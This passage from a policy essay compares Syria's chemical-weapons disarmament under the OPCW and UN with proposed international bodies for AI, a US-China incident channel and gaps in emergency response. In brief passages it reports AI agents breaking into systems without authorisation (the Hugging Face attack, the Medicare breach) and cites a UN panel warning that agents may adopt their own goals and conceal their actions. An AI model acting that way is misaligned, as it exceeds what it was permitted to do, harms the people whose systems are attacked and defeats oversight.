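| Destroy the most dangerous chemicals | 31 March 2014 | August 2014 |
| Destroy the production buildings | 15 March 2014 | 12 left in August 2014, the last destroyed in 2018 |
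| Destroy all the other chemicals | 30 June 2014 | January 2016 |

The Jordan Times blamed the delays on both the war and stalling by Assad's government. Both probably contributed, but they are hard to separate because a government that wants to stall can always say the road is unsafe. On 4 June 2014, Kaag told the Security Council that Syria would miss the final deadline, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's history of its work. About 7% of the declared material, roughly 95 tonnes, was still at one site that fighting had made hard to reach. The last delay was technical, as a company in Texas had to work out how to empty 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, some of them badly corroded.

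Syria had declared 1,328 tonnes of chemical weapons in all, according to OPCW's *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed*. Destroying it all by January 2016, 18 months late, was a good result for a country at war. The United States, with a much larger stockpile and no war at home, took until 2023 to destroy its own. The deadlines were useful even when Syria missed them, because inspectors could measure progress in tonnes and report every month how far behind it was.

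The joint mission closed on 30 September 2014. The OPCW kept the remaining work of seeing the production buildings destroyed and clearing up doubts about Syria's declaration, and a UN agency continued to provide its logistics. The handover was easy because the people who understood the task stayed on. But the mission closed once the declared chemicals were gone, before anyone knew whether the declaration was complete.

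### Separate bodies for separate questions

Chemical attacks continued while the ships were still loading. Many of them used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that water treatment plants need, so removing the declared stockpile could not prevent them. Four bodies came to share the job of investigating the attacks.

| Body | Created by | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission, since 2014 | OPCW's Director-General | Did somebody use a chemical weapon? |
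| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–2017 | UN Security Council | Who used it? |
| International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, since 2016 | UN General Assembly | What evidence could support a prosecution? |
| Investigation and Identification Team, since 2018 | OPCW member states | Who used it, in cases where the joint mechanism had not reported? |

There was a case for investigating whether chemical weapons had been used separately from who had used them. The Fact-Finding Mission needed the Syrian government's cooperation to visit sites under its control, and a government is more likely to admit inspectors who will only determine whether sarin was used than investigators who may also blame the government for using it. The drawback was that the mission could confirm an attack but not identify the attacker. Whoever investigated that had to start later, when witnesses had moved and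 samples had decayed.

The Security Council filled this gap in August 2015 by creating the joint mechanism with the OPCW. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for two mustard agent attacks. In October 2017 it blamed the government for a sarin attack that had killed at least 89 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town. This was a weakness, since they had to rely on samples that others had collected, but rebels held the town and it was dangerous to reach.

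Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's expiring mandate two days before the Khan Shaykhun report appeared, and vetoed two more extensions in November, so the mechanism closed. The Security Council had to renew the mandate regularly, which meant that any of the five permanent members could end the mechanism if they disliked its findings.

No country has a veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation its own investigation team. In April 2020 the team held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and to resolve doubts about its declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 member states suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as the Oman Observer reported. This was the first time they had suspended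 a member's voting rights, and it came four years after the attacks.

### Why enforcement stayed with the Security Council

The suspension was one of the strongest penalties the OPCW could impose by itself. Its members can also recommend joint measures, and they later voted to stop transfers of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Damascus 'Rejects' Watchdog Vote Curbing Chemical Exports to Syria*. The OPCW has to refer the case to the UN for anything stronger. Only the Security Council can authorise military force or impose sanctions that bind every country, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

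In Resolution 2118, the Security Council said it would "impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria broke the resolution's terms, as quoted in Al Arabiya's *U.N. Resolution orders destruction of Syria chemical weapons* (2013). But the resolution did not specify the measures, and adopting any would take another vote, which a permanent member could veto.

The two governments behind the deal already read it differently on the evening of the vote. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) records John Kerry, the American Secretary of State, telling the council that non-compliance would lead to action under Chapter VII. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that the text allowed no coercive measures and that violations had to be "100 per cent proven". Both governments could vote for the text because it was vague, and without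 both votes the chemicals would probably have stayed in Syria.

The dispute they had postponed came back in February 2017, when Western governments proposed sanctions over the attacks that the joint mechanism had attributed to Assad's forces. Russia and China vetoed the sanctions. After the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase without the council's approval, and in 2018 it struck again, this time with Britain and France. The strikes punished Assad but did not get inspectors into any undeclared sites.

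Lavrov's standard of proof also explains why the veto of the joint mechanism mattered. If the council would act only on a proven violation, a government that opposed sanctions could block them by closing the body that supplied the proof. The stages were sequential in Thompson's sense, so a failure at one held up every later stage.

Giving one body all three powers might have meant no mission at all, because Russia would almost certainly have refused to create an OPCW that could punish Syria. Separating the powers also limited the damage when the joint mechanism closed. The inspectors kept questioning Syria's declaration and the Fact-Finding Mission kept confirming attacks, which gave the new team of 2018 something to work from. The mistake was to leave the question of who was responsible with the one body where Russia, Assad's ally, had a veto.

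### What Syria had not declared

OPCW staff began finding gaps in Syria's declaration in 2014. They eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions, and had settled only seven of them by May 2026. While Assad ruled, they could compare documents and ask for explanations, but they could not search freely, even though the 2013 decision provided for unfettered access.

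Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and OPCW teams returned to Syria in March 2025 to work with the new government. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes what they had found by late May 2026. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW now suspected more than 100 others. Inspectors had visited over 20 of these. They found two chemical warfare agents in corroded, buried barrels, and dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. They also learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a site near Aleppo. The Syrian army is investigating the disappearance.

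In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed since 2014. On a visit to Damascus in October, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said the most urgent task was to assess the sites from which weapons might spread, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Syria's foreign minister said his government had handed over more than 100,000 documents. Dallafior was still praising Syria's cooperation on 24 November, Ibrahim (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

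The new government has consented far more fully than Assad did, but there are still obstacles:

- The convention makes Syria responsible for declaring its weapons, and the OPCW for checking the declaration. Today's ministers did not run the programme, so they have a duty to describe something they never saw. The OPCW has listed the equipment, training and expertise they lack, but it cannot write the declaration for them.
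- The old weapons are evidence. An American diplomat told the Security Council that the items for destruction included empty bombs and rockets of types linked to Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta, according to News' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026). Syria is preparing its first trial over chemical attacks. Inspectors want dangerous items gone quickly, while a prosecutor may want to show one to a court, so the destruction plans have to provide for preserving evidence.
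- The country is still dangerous. OPCW staff left on 17 March 2026 because of threats in the region and returned only after security improved. Syria says Israeli attacks have also forced the cancellation of some visits.

In July 2026 the OPCW gave Syria back its voting rights. The 2021 terms required Syria to first complete all the measures it had ignored in 2020, and as of May it had completed none. In November 2025, member states had changed the rule so that the Executive Council could take account of progress. Restoring the rights was fair to a government that had opened its sites, but the OPCW gave up its main penalty while much of the work remained. The SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, points out that the decision does not accept Syria's declaration as complete or affect anyone's criminal responsibility.

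In September, Russia's UN ambassador told the Security Council that Moscow still had "reasonable doubts" about the findings against Assad's government, and accused the OPCW of dragging out the process, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The council would probably still be deadlocked if it had to decide on penalties for the old attacks today.

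### Conditions that software would not meet

The removal of 2013 and 2014 went well partly because Syria gave the inspectors a finite list, and they could work through all of it. The stockpile was also physical, so once a tonne of mustard agent was aboard a ship, it was no longer in Syria. Even so, the inspectors could account only for what Syria had listed.

Removing a dangerous AI model in the same way would be harder because its weights can be copied. An inspector could watch a company delete the weights without learning whether copies exist elsewhere. The arrangement that let Denmark carry Syria's weapons without possessing them would not work either, since anyone who received the weights could run the model and the sender might still have a copy. Negotiators would do better to count something physical, such as the specialised chips that train models, as some proposed AI treaties do.

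The other two conditions were political: the great powers agreed, and the country being inspected consented. An AI agreement could in principle meet both. But in Syria's case, the United States and Russia agreed to disarm a weaker third country, which consented under the threat of air strikes. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Those two governments would have to accept inspectors at home, nobody could credibly threaten them with air strikes if they refused, and each could veto any Security Council penalty against it.

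## Proposed international bodies for AI

An international body for AI would need a way to avoid an American or Chinese veto in the Security Council. Some proposals do this by giving the body only scientific or advisory work. Another would rely on trade restrictions, which don't require a UN vote. A more drastic proposal would put the United States and China in charge of a worldwide halt.

### Eight jobs and four bodies

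*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that international institutions might do. Four concern the technology: researching how to make AI safe, building expert agreement on its risks and benefits, developing advanced models, and giving more countries access to them. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping governments apply them, checking compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper groups these jobs under four possible bodies.

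| Body | What it would do | Existing model | Main obstacles, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | The UN's climate panel | Little research to draw on; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | The UN's civil aviation agency | Slow standard-setting; states that won't join; deciding which systems to cover |
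| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous technology; poorer countries lack more than access |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing safety researchers away from AI companies |

The commission's work would be difficult partly because the field is new. Research on the dangers of advanced AI was scarce compared with the 14,000 scientific papers that one assessment by the climate panel drew on. Including members from every region would give the commission more authority but might make it harder for them to agree on anything useful.

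The governance organisation would have to persuade states to join. A government may stay out because it suspects its rivals will cheat, or because inspectors might learn its secrets. Ho and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI or computing power, possibly through the collaborative. The two bodies would then depend on each other, but keeping them separate still seems wise because the collaborative would exist to spread AI, while the governance organisation would sometimes have to withhold it.

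The safety project would need access to models that companies guard closely. Researchers may be able to design tests with the same access as customers, but to study how a model works inside they need its weights, which a visiting researcher could copy. The project could also make AI less safe by hiring safety staff away from AI companies, so Ho and colleagues suggest offering them joint appointments. They think the project could merge with the commission or the collaborative, and they don't claim that their way of dividing the work among institutions is the best one. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which build the kind of models the project would study.

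### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) bases its approach to enforcement on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but national governments, not the agency, have the power to ground planes. If American officials find that a country's supervision falls short of the agency's standards, they can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

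An International AI Organization (IAIO) would work in much the same way:

1. The IAIO sets minimum safety standards with the help of national regulators.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. It licenses the development and release of models above a certain size, perhaps 10²⁴ calculations, as well as the companies that train them and any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.
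3. The IAIO checks the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, then certifies the country.
4. Participating countries refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips.

A stricter version would make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a violator usually requires a new decision, and each government would rather let others bear the burden. Under the stricter version, the restrictions would already be law, and lifting them would take some effort from a government.

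National regulators, rather than the IAIO, would normally inspect AI companies, so a company's methods would stay with its own government and be less likely to reach a rival. A small country without enough specialists could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself. Trager and colleagues think the trade restrictions would probably survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization if they reduced the risks and no milder measure was reasonably available.

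Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create the aviation agency, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. This looks encouraging, but aircraft also improved enormously in those 75 years. The proposal is also modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its rules rose from 36% to 76% between 2012 and 2022, but the proposal acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much this has reduced money laundering.

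Trade measures can also be fast. After a Russian airliner from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in Egypt in 2015, Britain on its own stopped flights to and from that airport.

The threat of exclusion is weakest against the countries that matter most. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to UN panel figures in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A country that refused goods made with American AI would probably hurt itself more than the United States. Exclusion is also harder to enforce for AI than for aviation, because an aircraft has to land somewhere, while anyone can download a model whose weights are public. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that the stricter version could collapse if a few large markets left. They leave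 military AI to separate agreements.

### A halt run by two governments

Researchers at the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that no international standard could make the most advanced AI safe, because nobody yet knows how to align it with human values. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

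| Job | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Govern the agreement and change its rules | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |
| Coordinate the restrictions and the checks | A technical body |
| Find existing AI chips | Members' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies |
| Check how data centres use their chips | Inspectors with continuing physical access |
| Approve and monitor medium-sized training runs | The coalition's authorities |
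| Act against violators | Member states, starting with diplomacy and sanctions |

Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. To make secret training harder, the treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

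The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues recognise is controversial. Each year, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. If that continued, inspectors who began by watching groups of 16 chips would have to watch single chips within three years, since 16 ÷ 3³ is about 0.6. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous too. Scher and colleagues think members could enforce a ban because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview these people, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

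The technical body would coordinate the checks, but the United States and China would also do their own because they don't trust each other. Deciding how to respond to a violation would be harder. While the Council has only two members, neither can outvote the other, so it might be unable to act if one accused the other of cheating. The treaty's process for settling disputes is meant to prevent unnecessary "Protective Actions". If that process failed, each government would probably act on its own judgment, and could disrupt the other's project as well as impose sanctions.

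The case for the treaty depends largely on how likely superintelligence is to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would justify it. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller would find it hard to accept losing decades of benefits and tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but they consider the present course more dangerous, because a private company that built a superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They also admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

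The treaty may already be out of date in one respect. It concentrates on training, and the proposal warns that governments would also need to control the use of models once somebody had trained one that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI has since released three models that it rates Critical for hacking. That rating does not mean a catastrophe is likely, but negotiators would now have to consider controls on use, which the treaty was meant to make unnecessary.

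In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed putting the development and control of advanced AI in one organisation. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution allowed to build it. The consortium's members would ban all other development and share the benefits. This would end the race between companies, and the people judging the risks would work beside the people who built the models. But the consortium would have the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promotion and safety on a much larger scale, with no rival laboratory to contradict a careless safety finding. Scher and colleagues would halt development first, and they mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the halt.

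### The atomic energy agency as a model

Many people who want an international AI body compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments founded the agency in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. It helps countries use nuclear technology in power stations, medicine and farming. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

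OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported a similar agency for AI that year, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Supporters can point out that both sides in the Cold War accepted the IAEA's inspectorate and that few countries have built nuclear weapons.

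The IAEA combined promotion with inspection as part of a bargain in which countries that accepted inspectors also got help with nuclear technology. Ho and colleagues' collaborative could offer a similar bargain. But the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Much of that assistance came directly from other governments, so his finding does not show that the IAEA's own help did harm. The danger could be greater with AI, because a country that received a general-purpose model would get both its useful and its dangerous abilities.

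The agency's inspectors long focused on sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been inspecting. The agency then made more use of intelligence from its members. To protect that intelligence, it restricted access to a few staff and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues recommend similar rules for the IAIO, but they expect that leading AI countries would still keep some information to themselves.

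Referring violations to the UN Security Council has had mixed results. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea in 1993, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The board also reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The sanctions helped produce the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, though the United States left the agreement three years later. Trager and colleagues call the referral process "highly politicized" and want faster responses for AI.

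Another objection seems more serious. The permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exist to check those other countries. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with companies in the United States and China. Their governments have fewer shared interests on AI, and each would suspect the inspectors of passing secrets to the other.

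### One organisation or several

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued for a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. Institutions with different jobs need different members. Every country has a reason to join a scientific panel, for instance, but a military agreement needs above all the countries with the most advanced weapons. Existing organisations already do some of the work, and governments are unlikely to transfer it all to a new one.

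*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looks for lessons in the history of other international institutions. A central body has more political weight, avoids duplicate work, and helps poorer countries, which may be able to send specialists to one organisation but not to a dozen. If well designed, it can also stop governments from taking each dispute to whichever body suits them best.

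But a central body can be slow and hard to reform. Strict rules would keep some countries out, while rules that every country accepted might be too weak to matter. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could work for a coherent set of issues, but that a badly designed one that governments couldn't replace might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for now and wanted researchers to monitor whether the separate bodies organised themselves or left important work undone.

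Having several bodies gives some protection against a veto. When Russia closed one investigation of Syria's chemical attacks, another organisation could start its own. But this protection disappears if each body has a different job, because no other body would do the work of one that was closed.

### What existed by December 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings. The panel resembles Ho and colleagues' commission. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and UN staff neither direct their research nor approve their conclusions. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a fuller one in 2027. It found that institutions for independently assessing AI's capabilities and risks "remain embryonic", according to *Why the UN’s first scientific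 report on AI wants governments to act* in The Indian Express.

Ho and colleagues had feared that a broad commission might be too slow for AI. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) shows that the panel has so far worked fairly quickly. On 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved in the Hugging Face attack, the panel released a brief on the incident, which did not need governments to agree on every line. In it, the panel criticised lapses in basic cybersecurity and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. But the panel studies only non-military AI and cannot make a company hand over records, so its account of an incident depends heavily on what the company has disclosed.

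The dialogue focuses less on incidents. Its first meeting was due to begin in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). The dialogue gives countries without their own AI companies a chance to be heard, but it has no inspectors and cannot penalise anyone.

National testing institutes have their own network, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024. By mid-2025 its members had carried out three joint testing exercises, the last of them on AI agents. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. Britain coordinates it. The network helps its members compare methods, but it has no authority over companies, and China is not a member. UK AISI and CAISI, both members, still had to rely on their own resources when they assessed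 the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first discussed an emergency channel for AI at a meeting in California in 2023. Talks in Switzerland the next year went badly. According to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The idea of an emergency channel returned in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries.

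On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for incidents. China confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither statement named an agency to run the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House also gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

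US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing models before release. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as "proposed".

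Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a channel between the two governments would first require each to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and employ technical staff to share the reports. The first requirement alone could take years. No federal law required OpenAI to tell Washington about the server its agents had compromised in July, so American officials might have had nothing to tell Beijing.

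Setting the threshold for a warning will also be difficult. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised entry into systems in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would have excluded both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach. Triolo's would include them, but a government that reports every intrusion also reveals a good deal to its rival about what its models can do. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, so at least part of the channel would need staff at all hours.

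### Emergencies and repairs

The eight jobs that Ho and colleagues list do not include stopping an attack or repairing the damage. Existing bodies have the same gap, as the seven jobs in the first section show.

| Job | International body responsible in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test models | The network of institutes, for shared methods and exercises |
| Decide on release | None, though the European Commission can restrict models within the EU |
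| Warn those at risk | None for AI worldwide; the US-China channel would link only two governments |
| Stop an attack | None |
| Find out who is answerable | None, though the UN panel can study an incident |
| Repair the damage | None |
| Support the industry | Several, including UN agencies that promote AI for development |

Responders could make some use of existing arrangements for ordinary cyberattacks. National computer emergency teams exchange warnings through an association called FIRST. Police forces in countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime keep contacts on call day and night, and the UN has kept a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents since 2024. The EU has a reserve of private specialists who can help its members after a large attack. All of these could help a hospital after an AI agent broke into its systems, but none has the power to make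 a foreign company switch the agent off.

The IAEA offers a better model for reporting accidents and coordinating help than for inspections. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell other countries. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted two conventions through the agency. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across a border, and the other lets a country ask for help, which the agency coordinates. Neither gives the agency power over any country's reactors, which probably made it easier for governments to agree.

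Countries could adopt similar conventions for AI without first agreeing on who should inspect whom. But AI incidents would be harder to detect. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident with its own instruments, while Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. The conventions would therefore also need the reporting duties that Triolo describes.

Even then, an international response body would mostly coordinate. If an AI agent running in an American data centre attacked a Kenyan hospital, the company or the US government would have to stop it. The international body could keep a list of whom to call about each model and insist that someone always answer. Copies of a model with public weights would be harder to stop, because the body might need help from police in many countries at once.

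Rebuilding suits an international body better, because it takes longer and requires less force. In April 2022 criminals began attacking Costa Rica's government computers, disrupting tax collection and later health services. The president declared a national emergency in May. Foreign governments and companies sent some help early, but the United States did not announce a $25 million grant for recovery and better defences until March 2023. A standing fund could have paid sooner if governments had agreed beforehand on who would contribute and who could draw on it.
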